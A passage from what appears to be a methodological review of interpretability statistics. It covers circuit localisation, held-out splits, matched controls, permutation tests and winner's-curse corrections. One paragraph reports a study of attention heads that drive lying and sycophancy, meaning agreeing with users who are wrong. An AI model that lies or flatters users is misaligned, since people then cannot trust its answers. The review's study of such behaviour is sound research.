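Bayat Makou and colleagues offer the best reply to the argument from instability. They agree that searches return different circuits, but show that the circuits can be interchangeable. Their main task was copying, in which the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the words were, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. Three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

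The search program, ACDC, goes through the edges and removes each one whose loss barely changes the output. An edge $e$ goes if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\big) < \tau$$

where $C$ is the current circuit, $p$ is the distribution over next tokens, KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\tau$ is a threshold. This procedure explains how overdetermination can produce different circuits. If edges A and B can each do the same job, the program can safely remove whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes indispensable. Small differences between prompts can also tip the choice between edges whose effects are close to the threshold.

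In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band had an average Jaccard index of only 0.385, barely higher than the 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Yet in the four larger models, circuits worked nearly as well on other bands' prompts as on their own, averaging 86% to 95% accuracy on other bands and 88% to 96% on held-out prompts from their own band.

The researchers then looked for a common core. The strict core, made up of edges that appeared in all five conditions, recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. The heads known to perform copying were concentrated in the strict core. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the typical attention pattern for this task belonged to it.

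These results suggest that the models use one mechanism to copy, and that much of the variation between circuits comes from interchangeable edges. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six models, ablations confirmed that the models used different components for each rule, and the method found circuits that differed in structure and function.

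However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits found on common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the larger circuits that ACDC found for rarer words. The main task is also simple, and the largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters, so a more complex capability might involve several distinct mechanisms.

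The reply supports the idea that copying happens in a particular part of the model, but not the claim that a published list of edges is the only one. It also suggests that some of the instability Méloux and colleagues found comes from their gradient-based approximations. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used one of these approximations to find circuits the same size as ACDC's, the circuits reached only 2% to 15% accuracy in the four larger models.

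Their data also show how much a sufficiency claim depends on the test. Many researchers keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges the search rejected. The strict core in Pythia-1.4B reached about 97% accuracy when tested this way, but 12% with only its own edges.

The circuits are also enough for copying only while the rest of the model receives ordinary activity from a similar prompt. In the main tests, edges outside the circuit carried activations from a similar prompt in which the repeated words had been replaced. When the researchers set those activations to zero instead, the circuits' performance fell to near chance in the three largest models.

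### The strongest evidence for localisation

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, report some of the largest effects from the smallest sets of attention heads. They searched six Llama and Qwen models, each with 512 to 1,920 heads, for those that matter for mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming.

Ablating every head separately takes one evaluation per head. The researchers needed far fewer because they assumed that only a few heads matter for a task and that the effects of those heads roughly add up.

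1. They ablated a random subset of heads and measured accuracy on the task. For mathematics, they used 100 word problems from a dataset called GSM8K.
2. They repeated this with other subsets, often only 100 in total, making sure that each head was ablated about equally often.
3. They fitted a regression that estimates each head's effect and sets most effects to zero:

$$\min_{b,\,x}\ \frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |x_j|$$

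Here $y_i$ is the accuracy in the $i$-th of $M$ evaluations, $a_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was ablated in that evaluation and 0 otherwise, $x_j$ is the effect of head $j$, $b$ is the accuracy with no head ablated, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the regression favours zeros. They then ablated the five heads with the most negative effects and tested the model on the full datasets.

In the six models, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 22.8 to 60.5 points, while average accuracy on four general tests fell by at most 1.3 points. These effects should be largely free of the winner's curse, because the full dataset is much larger than the 100 problems used for the search. The heads also mattered on another dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the five heads chosen on GSM8K lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60.2 points, and disabling five heads chosen on arithmetic lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 37.2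 points.

Two heads accounted for most of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating only those two lowered the GSM8K score by 35 points, and an earlier study had independently found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The rest of the list was unstable. With 100 evaluations, the method found on average only a third of the top five heads identified by ablating every head separately. This looks like the case of a few large effects among many small ones, with the remaining places filled by chance.

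The evidence for specificity is good but partly a result of how Bair and colleagues chose the heads. They excluded "universal" heads, which matter for many tasks, from their results. Ablating one such head in Llama-3.1-8B lowers mathematics scores by 81.3 points, more than ablating all five mathematics heads together, and lowers general scores by 37.9. The model's mathematical performance therefore depends on much more than those five heads. Bair and colleagues also report that a model left with mainly its task-specific heads performed poorly, so these heads are not sufficient.

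Not every capability localised this well. In Llama-3.1-8B, no method found heads whose ablation caused a large drop in scores on tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, ablating a single head reduced scores on these tests to near chance, but it did the same to a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That head probably helps with the question format, so the drop is not evidence that it stores hazardous knowledge.

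Li and colleagues selected heads using prompts that looked nothing like the final task. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols, such as 50 Bs, 150 Cs and 50 As, and measured how swapping the numbers of Bs and Cs changed the model's preference between two answer words. They looked for small sets of heads that removed this change when ablated and reproduced it when patched.

Depending on the order of the symbols, ablating 1 to 12 of the model's 384 heads removed 66% to 92% of the change. On new pairs of counts, ablating the same heads removed slightly less, 61% to 84%. This strongly supports the claim that a few heads account for most of the change on this narrow task.

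In the final task, the model read 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered yes or no when asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. It was right 77.2% of the time. Ablating eight heads chosen only on symbolic prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads matched by size and layer. Ablating eight heads chosen on similar reports lowered accuracy on new reports by 15.2 points.

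Luck in the symbolic search can't have inflated the 8.2-point drop, because that search used no reports. But the drop is modest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the heads chosen on symbols account for about 30% of the model's lead over guessing, while the heads chosen on reports account for about 56%. Li and colleagues give no confidence interval for these drops. In a separate, larger experiment, heads chosen on symbols lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in the same model, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2.

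It is also unclear what the heads do. They might weigh evidence or simply help the model write "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish the two. The effect depends on the answer words. Heads chosen with one pair of words removed 77% of the change when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog".

### Heads that don't carry the operation

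A component can be necessary for a computation without determining which computation the model performs. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examined this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

Quirke ranked heads by how much ablating them harmed performance on one type of question, minus the most it harmed performance on any other type. Choosing by this difference favours heads whose effect on the target type is overestimated by chance and whose effects on other types are underestimated, so the chosen heads can look more specific than they are. With only 25 questions of each type, the bias could be considerable. Quirke tested 18 combinations of model and question type, including a control type about facts, and 13 had a set of up to five heads that passed the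 test for specificity.

Quirke then ran three more tests on the heads. The first two checked whether a simple classifier could read the type of question from the heads' activations, and whether restoring a head's original activations repaired the damage from ablating it. In the last test, Quirke patched activations from a question that required one operation into a question that required another. If the heads carried the operation, the model should switch to the one from the first question.

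In Qwen2.5-7B, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other question types. Restoring the leading head's activations on the question reversed 82% of the effect of ablating it. But patching changed the scores without specifically transferring addition. Patching from an addition question into a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, less than the 1.338 nats from patching from another subtraction question.

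None of the eight heads and sets of heads that passed the repair test also passed the transfer test. This is good evidence that a head can be necessary without being enough to select an operation, but it doesn't show that no component selects one. Quirke ran the full test in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and question type, and the test may not be sensitive enough to detect such a component. On another set of prompts, a direction known to represent a task raised success from 26.7% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. The head tests were like the second case, so even a head that carried the operation might have failed.

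### Which claims each study supports

The verdicts below concern the sets that each team studied. A dash means that the study gives little or no evidence.

| Study | Effect | Share | Sufficiency | Specificity | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Méloux and colleagues | – | – | Varies widely by model and task | – | Evidence against a single edge list |
| Jiang and Zhang | Yes | – | – | No, the heads also affect retrieval | No |
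| Bayat Makou and colleagues | Yes | Yes, removing a circuit leaves almost no accuracy | Yes, if the rest of the model receives a similar prompt | – | No for edges, probably yes for the mechanism |
| Bair and colleagues | Yes | Large, but universal heads matter more | No | Mostly, after removing universal heads | – |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Most of the symbolic effect, about 30% of the lead over guessing on reports | – | Unclear | – |
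| Quirke | Yes | – | Not for switching operations in the tests run | Often, but possibly inflated | – |

Localisation claims should reflect these differences. Bair and colleagues' results support the claim that Llama-3.1-8B needs a few particular heads for much of its mathematics and hardly needs them for the general tests. That isn't enough to say its mathematical ability is located in those heads, because they can't do mathematics without the rest of the model and nobody has ruled out other sets with a similar effect.

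## Fresh data and matched controls

If a team measures a chosen feature on data that played no part in choosing it, luck in the search can't inflate the result. Yin and Small (2026), in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, trace this approach to the statistician David Cox, who proposed in 1975 that researchers choose a hypothesis on one part of a dataset and test it on another. An accurately measured effect can still mislead if many other features would have had the same effect, so the team also has to run the same test on controls.

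### Building, choosing and measuring

Attention heads exist before a study starts, so a search over heads may need only two sets of data. A team that also trains an SAE or fits a direction needs three.

1. Divide the data into three parts at random before running any experiment.
2. Build on the first part. This covers anything fitted to data, such as an SAE, a probe or a steering direction.
3. Choose on the second part. Compare the candidates, layers and strengths, then write down the winner and the exact test it will face.
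4. Measure the winner once on the third part, and report the result whatever it is.

Building features and choosing among them require separate data because a fitted direction partly reflects chance patterns in the prompts used to fit it. It will look better on those prompts than on new ones, and the difference is largest for the most flexible fitting methods. The third part of the data, reserved for measurement, can be used only once. If a team dislikes the result, changes the feature and measures again, it is using that part to choose as well.

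*Copying Before Suppression* used four sets of prompts to study an error that Pythia models tend to make early in training. In sentences about Mary and John, the models rank the name that appears twice above the right one, and the researchers suspected attention heads that copy the repeated name. On the first set, they replaced the output of each head separately and kept the heads whose replacement helped the right name, which left 21 of 144 in the released 160M model. They ranked these heads on the second set and froze the list. The replacement was each head's average output on prompts without a repeated name, so they computed the averages on a third set and measured the effect on a fourth, which shared no names or templates with the third.

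### Splitting between templates

Prompts from the same template share much of their noise, so splitting the data can fail almost completely to remove the winner's curse if each template has prompts in both halves. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the noise of 2 points came from 10 templates with 10 prompts each, and differences between templates accounted for 74% of the variance between prompts. The choice of templates therefore accounts for about 97% of the variance of the average effect.

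Suppose the team measures the winner on 100 new prompts from the same 10 templates. The errors in the two measurements have a correlation of 0.97, so the winner's effect, which averaged 8.6 points on the original prompts, averages 8.4 on the new ones. The team would believe it had replicated the effect, but the true effect is 1.7, and most of the rest is error that the two sets of prompts share. If the team instead chooses the winner using five of the templates and measures it on the other five, the second measurement is right on average.

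The same applies to passages from one document, questions put to one persona, or any other examples whose random errors could be correlated. The team should keep each such group on one side of the split and calculate confidence intervals by group. *Copying Before Suppression* shows how much this can change the intervals. Its stricter score, the three-name margin, is the right name's logit minus the higher logit of two wrong names, one repeated in the prompt and one absent from it. In a separately trained 160M model, replacing the selected heads raised this margin by 0.115. The 95% interval was 0.047 to 0.184 when the researchers resampled only the name pairs, but −0.072 to 0.292 when they resampled the templates too. Even the wider interval is rough because there were only four groups of templates.

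### The cost of splitting

Holding out prompts for measurement leaves fewer for the search, which then picks worse features. The table applies the normal model to 10,000 features whose true effects have a spread of 1 point. The team has 1,600 independent prompts, and using them all for one measurement would give a noise of 0.5 points.

| Share used to choose | Winner's true effect (points) | Standard error when measured | Effect in standard errors |
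|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 | 0.53 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 0.58 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 3.1 | 0.71 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 3.3 | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 3.4 | No data left | – |

The split matters little between about 20% and 50%. Yin and Small likewise recommend accepting any split with nearly the best power in studies of treatments such as exposure to second-hand smoke. The best fraction, however, depends on the correction for multiple comparisons.

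A team that only wants to show that a feature has some effect may do better without a split. With all 1,600 prompts, the winner's estimate would average 8.6 standard errors, 4.0 above the Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 features. With an even split, it would average 4.4 standard errors, only 2.5 above the ordinary threshold of 1.96. The split does, however, give the team an unbiased estimate of the effect's size.

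### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost data by using every prompt for both choosing and measuring features, but never for both in the same search. The team divides the prompts into, for example, five parts. It chooses a feature on four of them, measures that feature on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been used for measurement once, and averages the five results. In the example above, each search would use 1,280 prompts, and the chosen feature would have a true effect of 3.4 points on average. The standard error of the combined estimate would be about 0.5 points, compared with 0.71 for an even split.

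However, the five searches may pick five different features. The average then measures how well the search method's winners, each chosen using 1,280 prompts, do on new prompts, rather than the effect of any particular feature.

Agreement between the searches doesn't fully solve this. If all five pick the same feature and the parts are equally large, the cross-fitted estimate is that feature's average over all 1,600 prompts, which the team would have reported without any split. Cross-fitting is unbiased only on average over many studies, because results that are too high when the searches agree balance results that are too low when they disagree. A team that wants to estimate the effect of one named feature should keep some data out of every search.

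*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), a study of prompts that override a word's usual meaning, uses a method closely related to cross-fitting. In each of 200 random splits, the researchers picked the best combination of layer, site and token positions on one set of items and tested it on the others. They report the average result, an interval based on the splits, and how often the result was positive. All the splits reuse the same items, so adding more splits can make the average look more precise without adding information about new items.

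### When any similar set would do

Suppose a team ablates ten selected heads and accuracy on held-out prompts falls by 12 points, with a standard error of 1. If ablating ten random heads lowers accuracy by 11 points, the selected heads matter little more than random ones. The 12-point estimate is still correct, so measuring it again on fresh data would not reveal the problem.

Each control in the table keeps something about the selected part the same, so that it can't explain a difference between the two.

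| Control | What it keeps the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random set | Number of parts | Ablating this many parts always has the effect |
| Layer-matched set | Number of parts in each layer | These layers matter, whichever parts the team picks |
| Set matched on activity or output | How active the parts are or how strongly they write | Any equally active or strong parts would do |
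| Random direction | Size of the change | Any change this large has the effect |
| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | Data and fitting method | The method finds an influential direction whatever the labels |
| Randomised network | Architecture, and sometimes the token embeddings | The result doesn't depend on what the network learned |

Random sets are the simplest controls. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed up to 800 attention heads that helped a classifier predict whether the model's output was correct, and compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of random heads. But selected heads often cluster in a few layers, unlike a random set drawn from the whole network.

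*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares the heads that matter most for lying with those that matter most for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user who is wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, the two top-15 lists shared 13 heads, when about one would be expected by chance. This might be because both lists favour the same layers, so the researchers shuffled the heads only within each layer. The overlap remained significant in all eight models they tested this way (p < 0.0001).

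Steering needs its own controls because any large enough change can spoil a model's output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) subtracted three feature directions at once from the activations of Qwen3-1.7B. Afterward, 7 of 72 answers, including recipes for tomato soup, had meaningless codes instead of content. The same fault appeared in only 6 of 2,400 answers when a random direction changed the activations by about the same amount. It appeared in none of the 360 answers produced with five other sets of three features, which were matched to the original set on combined length and on being nearly perpendicular.

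The matched sets damaged answers in other ways, though. Between 8% and 54% of their answers were degenerate by a standard measure, for example because they repeated a word over and over, compared with 4% for the original three features. The controls therefore support the claim that the original features cause an unusual kind of damage, but not that they cause more damage. The comparison also favours the original features because the detector looks for the type of code they produced.

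Scrambled labels test whether the fitting method itself produces an effect. They accounted for most of the largest effect in Eftekharizadeh's study of self-explanations, but they can also confirm that an effect is specific. *Copying Before Suppression* fitted a direction that distinguishes repeated names from new ones. Removing four times this direction lowered the share of prompts on which the model preferred the right name from 31.7% to 23.0%, while removing random directions or one fitted to scrambled labels had almost no effect. The hypothesis still failed, because it had predicted that the share would rise.

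Probing a randomised network measures how much a probe can predict without any learned computation. In one experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations. It explained about 45% of the variance from the token embeddings, before any layer had run, and about 38% after the embeddings had passed through layers with random weights. The baseline for judging whether the trained layers learned anything about geography is therefore 38%, not zero. A probe on the trained model's last layer exceeded this baseline.

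### Two hundred sets of matched heads

The matched controls in *Copying Before Suppression* were unusually demanding. The six measurements used for matching were:

- attention to each of the three name positions (three measurements)
- the size of the head's output
- how strongly that output favours the repeated name
- how well the head's values distinguish one name from another

Each of the 200 control sets had as many heads as the selected set, and the researchers tested all the sets on the same held-out prompts.

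A p-value follows from counting the controls that do at least as well as the selected set:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls at least as large}}{1 + \text{number of controls}}$$

The 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator counts the selected set itself, so $p$ can never be zero. With 200 controls, the smallest possible value is $1/201$, or about 0.005.

| Model | Score | Selected heads | Highest control | p |
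|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released 160M | Right minus repeated name | +1.092 | +0.056 | 0.005 |
| Released 160M | Three-name margin | +0.410 | +0.054 | 0.005 |
| Separately trained 160M | Right minus repeated name | +0.319 | +0.316 | 0.005 |
| Separately trained 160M | Three-name margin | +0.240 | +0.250 | 0.015 |

The clear separation reported earlier comes from the released model. In the separately trained model, the selected heads were barely above the best control on one score and below it on the other. The first three rows have the same p-value even though the separation in the third is tiny, so a team should report the range of the controls as well as the p-value.

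The strong controls in the second model may consist of copying heads that the search missed. Two of the six measurements used for matching, how strongly a head favours the repeated name and how well it distinguishes names, come close to describing copying itself. The controls therefore don't show that the selected heads fail to copy names. If the controls do copy names, that would count against the claim that the selected set is the only one, but not against the claim that copying causes the preference for the wrong name.

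The selected heads raised this model's three-name margin by 0.240 in this test and by 0.115 in the earlier one. Both tests used held-out prompts, so selection can't explain the difference. The difference shows how much an unbiased estimate can still depend on the prompts.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

The controls so far test a set after the search. Robbani used a max-statistic permutation test, which instead accounts for the whole search. It shuffles the labels repeatedly and keeps only the largest score from each shuffle. These scores estimate how high the search's best score would be by chance if there were no real effect.

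In an invented example, a team measures the activity of three features on six prompts, looking for one that is more active on harmful prompts.

| Prompt | Label | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmful | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Harmful | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | Harmful | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | Harmless | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | Harmless | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | Harmless | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Feature A has the largest difference, with an average that is 5 higher on harmful prompts. There are 20 ways to label three of the six prompts as harmful, and A reaches a difference of 5 only with the real labels. If the team had chosen A in advance, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. But if prompts 2, 4 and 5 had been labelled harmful, B would have had the largest difference, at 6, and with prompts 3, 5 and 6, C would have had the largest, at 5.7. The largest difference is therefore at least 5 under three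 of the 20 labellings, so the p-value for the search is 3/20, or 0.15.

Bonferroni also gives 0.15 here. If C had been a copy of B, the permutation test would give 0.10 because both would reach 5 under the same labelling, while Bonferroni would still give 0.15.

The repeated search should include every choice the team could have made. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that four heads of Gemma 4 31B, selected by ablation, were all among the top 38 of 192 heads on a score for copying text. The probability of this by chance is

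$$\frac{38}{192}\times\frac{37}{191}\times\frac{36}{190}\times\frac{35}{189} \approx 0.0013$$

The researchers could also have used two other scores or two other cut-offs. When they picked the best-looking combination for every shuffle, the p-value rose tenfold to 0.0133.

The team also has to keep related data together when it shuffles. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared answers to questions such as "what fascinates you?" with answers to practical requests. In 200 shuffles, none of the 32,000 latents showed a difference as large as the largest real one. But they shuffled individual answers, and each prompt had supplied 100. This spreads each prompt's answers almost evenly between the two groups, which makes the shuffled differences smaller than they would be if whole prompts were shuffled, so the p-value is probably too low.

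Ablation effects have no labels to shuffle, so a team can instead flip the sign of each template's average effect at random. This assumes that ablation does nothing on average and that its effects are symmetrical around zero.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied random controls to the dictionary itself. They compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with three restricted kinds. The first kept the directions that the latents write fixed at their random starting values. The second did the same for the directions that detect when a latent should be active. The third let the written directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random start at 0.8 or higher.

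The restricted SAEs came close to the ordinary ones on standard tests. They scored 0.87 versus 0.90 on how well a language model could describe the latents, 0.69 versus 0.72 on predicting a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 versus 0.72 on editing facts without disturbing related ones.

These figures overstate how random the SAEs were. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that it has learned. Learning the written directions did help, since the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62 when they were completely fixed and 0.72 to 0.74 for ordinary SAEs. The single-latent test was less informative. At one setting, SAEs with fixed written directions and ordinary SAEs both scored 0.70, while SAEs with fixed detecting directions scored 0.65. Guessing gives 0.50.

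Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores partly to the size of the dictionary. The test uses the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and some of them will match the concept by chance. Fresh text would not expose this, because a random direction that lines up with a concept will still do so on new text. A team that finds a latent for a concept should therefore check whether the best latent in an equally large random dictionary does as well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

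### What null controls miss

A null control is a candidate that a good test should reject, such as a random direction. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) argues that even if a test rejects every null control, the candidates it accepts may not be what they seem.

The researchers trained SAEs at two layers in each of two Pythia models, using 60% of the data for training, 20% for labelling the latents and 20% for interventions. They labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 nulls, including random directions and scrambled latents, failed this test.

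They then took the 150 most strongly labelled latents from each layer and ablated them one at a time. If the label describes what a latent does, ablation should harm predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions. They could test 405 of the latents against controls, which had similar activity but different labels. Of these latents, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The labels therefore carry information about what the latents do, but more than half of the accepted latents failed this test.

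A failure could also mean that the ablation test is too weak. To check, the researchers built positive controls, which are directions designed to affect the labelled token. In Pythia-160M, the test detected 90% of these controls but only 40% of the labelled latents, so the test's weakness explains little of the gap. In Pythia-410M, ablating the controls often had the wrong effect, so a failure in that model is weak evidence about the latent.

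The result also depended on the intervention. When the researchers activated latents where they are normally inactive, 65% affected the labelled token as expected, and 70% passed this test, the ablation test, or both. Using ablation alone would therefore have missed some latents that influence the token.

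## Correcting estimates after selection

A team can't always hold out data. A search may have used every available example of a rare behaviour, or a reader may want to reassess a published effect but be unable to repeat the experiment. Statisticians have developed methods that correct an estimate, or adjust its confidence interval, using only the data from the search. These methods rely instead on assumptions about the noise, the true effects or the rule that picked the winner. Most of them come from genetics, medicine, economics and product testing, so using them on parts of a language model means applying them in a new setting.

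### Learning from the other candidates

Empirical Bayes methods use the estimates for all the candidates to estimate how much the true effects vary, then shrink the winner's estimate accordingly. Under the normal model, the variance of the true effects is the variance of the estimates minus the variance of the noise. Berman and colleagues describe a version that shrinks every estimate towards the average across candidates. They warn that the variance of the true effects is hard to estimate from a few candidates, and that the correction can make the estimate for a truly outstanding candidate too small.

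Tweedie's formula doesn't require the true effects to follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. Robbins reported it in 1956, and Bradley Efron studied it as a correction for selection in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). If the noise is normal with standard deviation $s$, the expected true effect of a candidate with estimate $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid y] = y + s^2\,\frac{d}{dy}\ln f(y)$$

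where $f$ is the density of the estimates across all candidates. If the number of candidates falls steeply as the estimates rise, a feature with a high estimate is probably one of the many weaker features that got lucky. The slope of $\ln f$ is then strongly negative and the correction is large. If $f$ is normal, the formula gives the same answer as the normal model.

Suppose a team measures 100,000 features with a noise of 2 points. Unknown to the team, 99,000 have no effect, and the true effects of the other 1,000 have a standard deviation of 6 points. The team counts how many estimates lie within one point below and one point above the feature of interest. The midpoints of these two bands are one point apart, so the slope is roughly the difference between the logarithms of the counts. For an estimate of 8 points, the formula gives

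$$8 + 2^2 \times \ln\frac{28}{51} \approx 5.6 \text{ points}$$

| Estimate | Features within a point below | Features within a point above | Tweedie's formula | Correct answer | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 21 | 16 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 51 | 28 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 524 | 148 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4,416 | 1,686 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

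The correct adjusted value for an estimate is the average true effect of all features with that estimate. This value falls sharply as the estimate drops from 8 points to 6. The genetics paper *Leveraging effect size distributions to improve polygenic risk scores* explains this pattern by splitting the expected effect into the probability that the effect is real and its expected size if it is. For an estimate of 8 points, the probability is 81% and the expected size is 7.2 points. For an estimate of 6 points, they are only 15% and 5.4 points.

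The formula is least reliable for the features that matter most, because few candidates have estimates near the winner's. By chance, the band above 12 points could easily contain 6 or 12 features instead of 9, and the corrected estimate would then be 9.2 or 12.0. Researchers therefore usually fit a smooth curve to the counts first, but the far end of the curve still depends on very few features.

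### Dawid's argument

In 1994 the statistician A. P. Dawid argued that a Bayesian analysis needs no further adjustment for selection. García Rasines explains the argument and its limits in *Notes. Week 5*, which are university lecture notes. A Bayesian analysis combines a prior, the distribution of true effects before seeing the data, with the data to get a posterior. In the example, features with an estimate of 8 points have an average true effect of 5.8. Learning that one of these features won the search does not change its posterior, because the full list of estimates already shows which feature won.

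The algebra is short. Let $\pi(\mu)$ be the prior and $f(y \mid \mu)$ the probability density of the estimate given the true effect. If $S$ is the set of estimates the team would report, then for any reported estimate

$$\pi(\mu \mid y, S) = \frac{\pi(\mu)\,f(y\mid\mu)/P(S)}{\int \pi(m)\,f(y\mid m)\,dm\,/P(S)} = \pi(\mu \mid y)$$

The probability of being reported, $P(S)$, cancels.

The argument requires the right prior. If the team assumes a flat prior, an effect of 1,000 points is as plausible as one of 1 point, and the expected effect is the uncorrected estimate. García Rasines points out that a flat prior is therefore a strong assumption after selection, although many researchers regard it as neutral.

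A normal prior fitted to all the features causes the opposite error, as it did in the earlier search with ten real effects. Here it shrinks every estimate to 8% of its original size, so the team would report 1.0 point for the top feature in the table instead of 10.8.

The argument also fails if a team repeats an experiment on one feature until the result passes a threshold, then reports only the last run. The feature has the same true effect in every run, so the probability of passing no longer cancels. The posterior is proportional to $\pi(\mu)f(y\mid\mu)/\varphi(\mu)$, where $\varphi(\mu)$ is the probability that a run passes if the true effect is $\mu$. Dividing by $\varphi(\mu)$ gives more weight to small effects, which seldom pass.

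### Hybrid shrinkage

Hybrid shrinkage is the heavy-tailed method, mentioned earlier, that Mudd and colleagues use for product tests. It gives each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the size of its estimate:

$$v = \frac{y^2+\tau}{4}, \qquad \text{corrected estimate} = \frac{v}{v+s^2}\,y$$

Here $\tau$ is the variance of true effects, which they estimate from past experiments.

In simulations where the prior was right, ordinary shrinkage with one variance for all experiments removed the selection bias. When the true effects had very heavy tails, it did worse than no correction, and the hybrid method did better than both. In another simulation, an experiment had to succeed on two related measures, but the analysis used only one. The hybrid method was less biased than ordinary shrinkage when the two measures were strongly correlated, but it had a larger mean squared error.

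Mudd and colleagues also tested the method on 167 product experiments that Meta had run and later repeated. On average, the hybrid estimates were 21% closer to the repeated results than the original estimates were, compared with 12% for ordinary shrinkage. The repeated results are noisy too, so even perfect estimates would not match them exactly.

SAE latents may differ from product changes, because most latents may have no effect on a given behaviour. For the five features in the table, the hybrid formula gives 10.8, 8.6, 6.4, 4.2 and 2.0 points. It does well for the largest estimates but gives 4.2 where the correct answer is 0.8, because it doesn't account for the 99% of features with no effect. A team with estimates for thousands of features would do better with Tweedie's formula, at least for estimates that have many others close to them in value.

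### Conditional inference

Conditional inference makes no assumption about how true effects vary. It asks which true effects would make the winner's estimate unsurprising, given that the feature won. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed this approach for winners in *Inference on Winners* (2024). If the errors are independent and the runner-up's estimate is $a$, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution with everything below $a$ cut off. The probability of an estimate of at least $y$ is then

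$$P(Y \ge y \mid Y \ge a) = \frac{1-\Phi\big((y-\mu)/s\big)}{1-\Phi\big((a-\mu)/s\big)}$$

The corrected estimate is the value of $\mu$ for which this probability is 50%, so it is equally likely to be too high or too low. The values of $\mu$ that give 2.5% and 97.5% are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

The same formula works when $a$ is a significance threshold. Hung and Fithian used this kind of adjustment for the psychology replications. In the invented steering experiment, the estimate was 9 points with a standard error of 4. If the team would have reported only an increase of at least 7.84 points, the corrected estimate is 0.3 points.

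Suppose the winner's estimate is 9 points with a standard error of 2. Without a correction, the 95% interval is 5.1 to 12.9 points.

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 9.0 | 4.9 to 12.9 |
| 8.0 | 6.9 | −6.0 to 12.6 |
| 8.8 | −4.7 | −65 to 11.1 |

A winner far ahead of the runner-up needs almost no correction. When the winner is barely ahead, the interval becomes so wide that it is useless. If the true effect were 9 points, an estimate that beat 8.8 would usually beat it by more than 0.2, so a narrow win is evidence of a smaller effect. But any very low true effect also predicts a narrow win, and the data can hardly distinguish −10 from −50. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives an approximation for the ends of such intervals. For a winning margin of $\delta$, the lower end is near

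$$a + \frac{s^2\ln 0.025}{\delta} + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

This goes to minus infinity as $\delta$ approaches zero.

Narrow wins are normal in large searches. In the earlier example with 10,000 features and a noise of 2 points, the winner leads by about 0.6 points on average, and with that margin the interval would extend about 25 points below the runner-up's estimate. Conditional inference also leaves useful information unused in such a search. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* points out that, in genetic studies, a correction based on a threshold does not use data from the other candidates, whereas empirical Bayes uses data from all of them.

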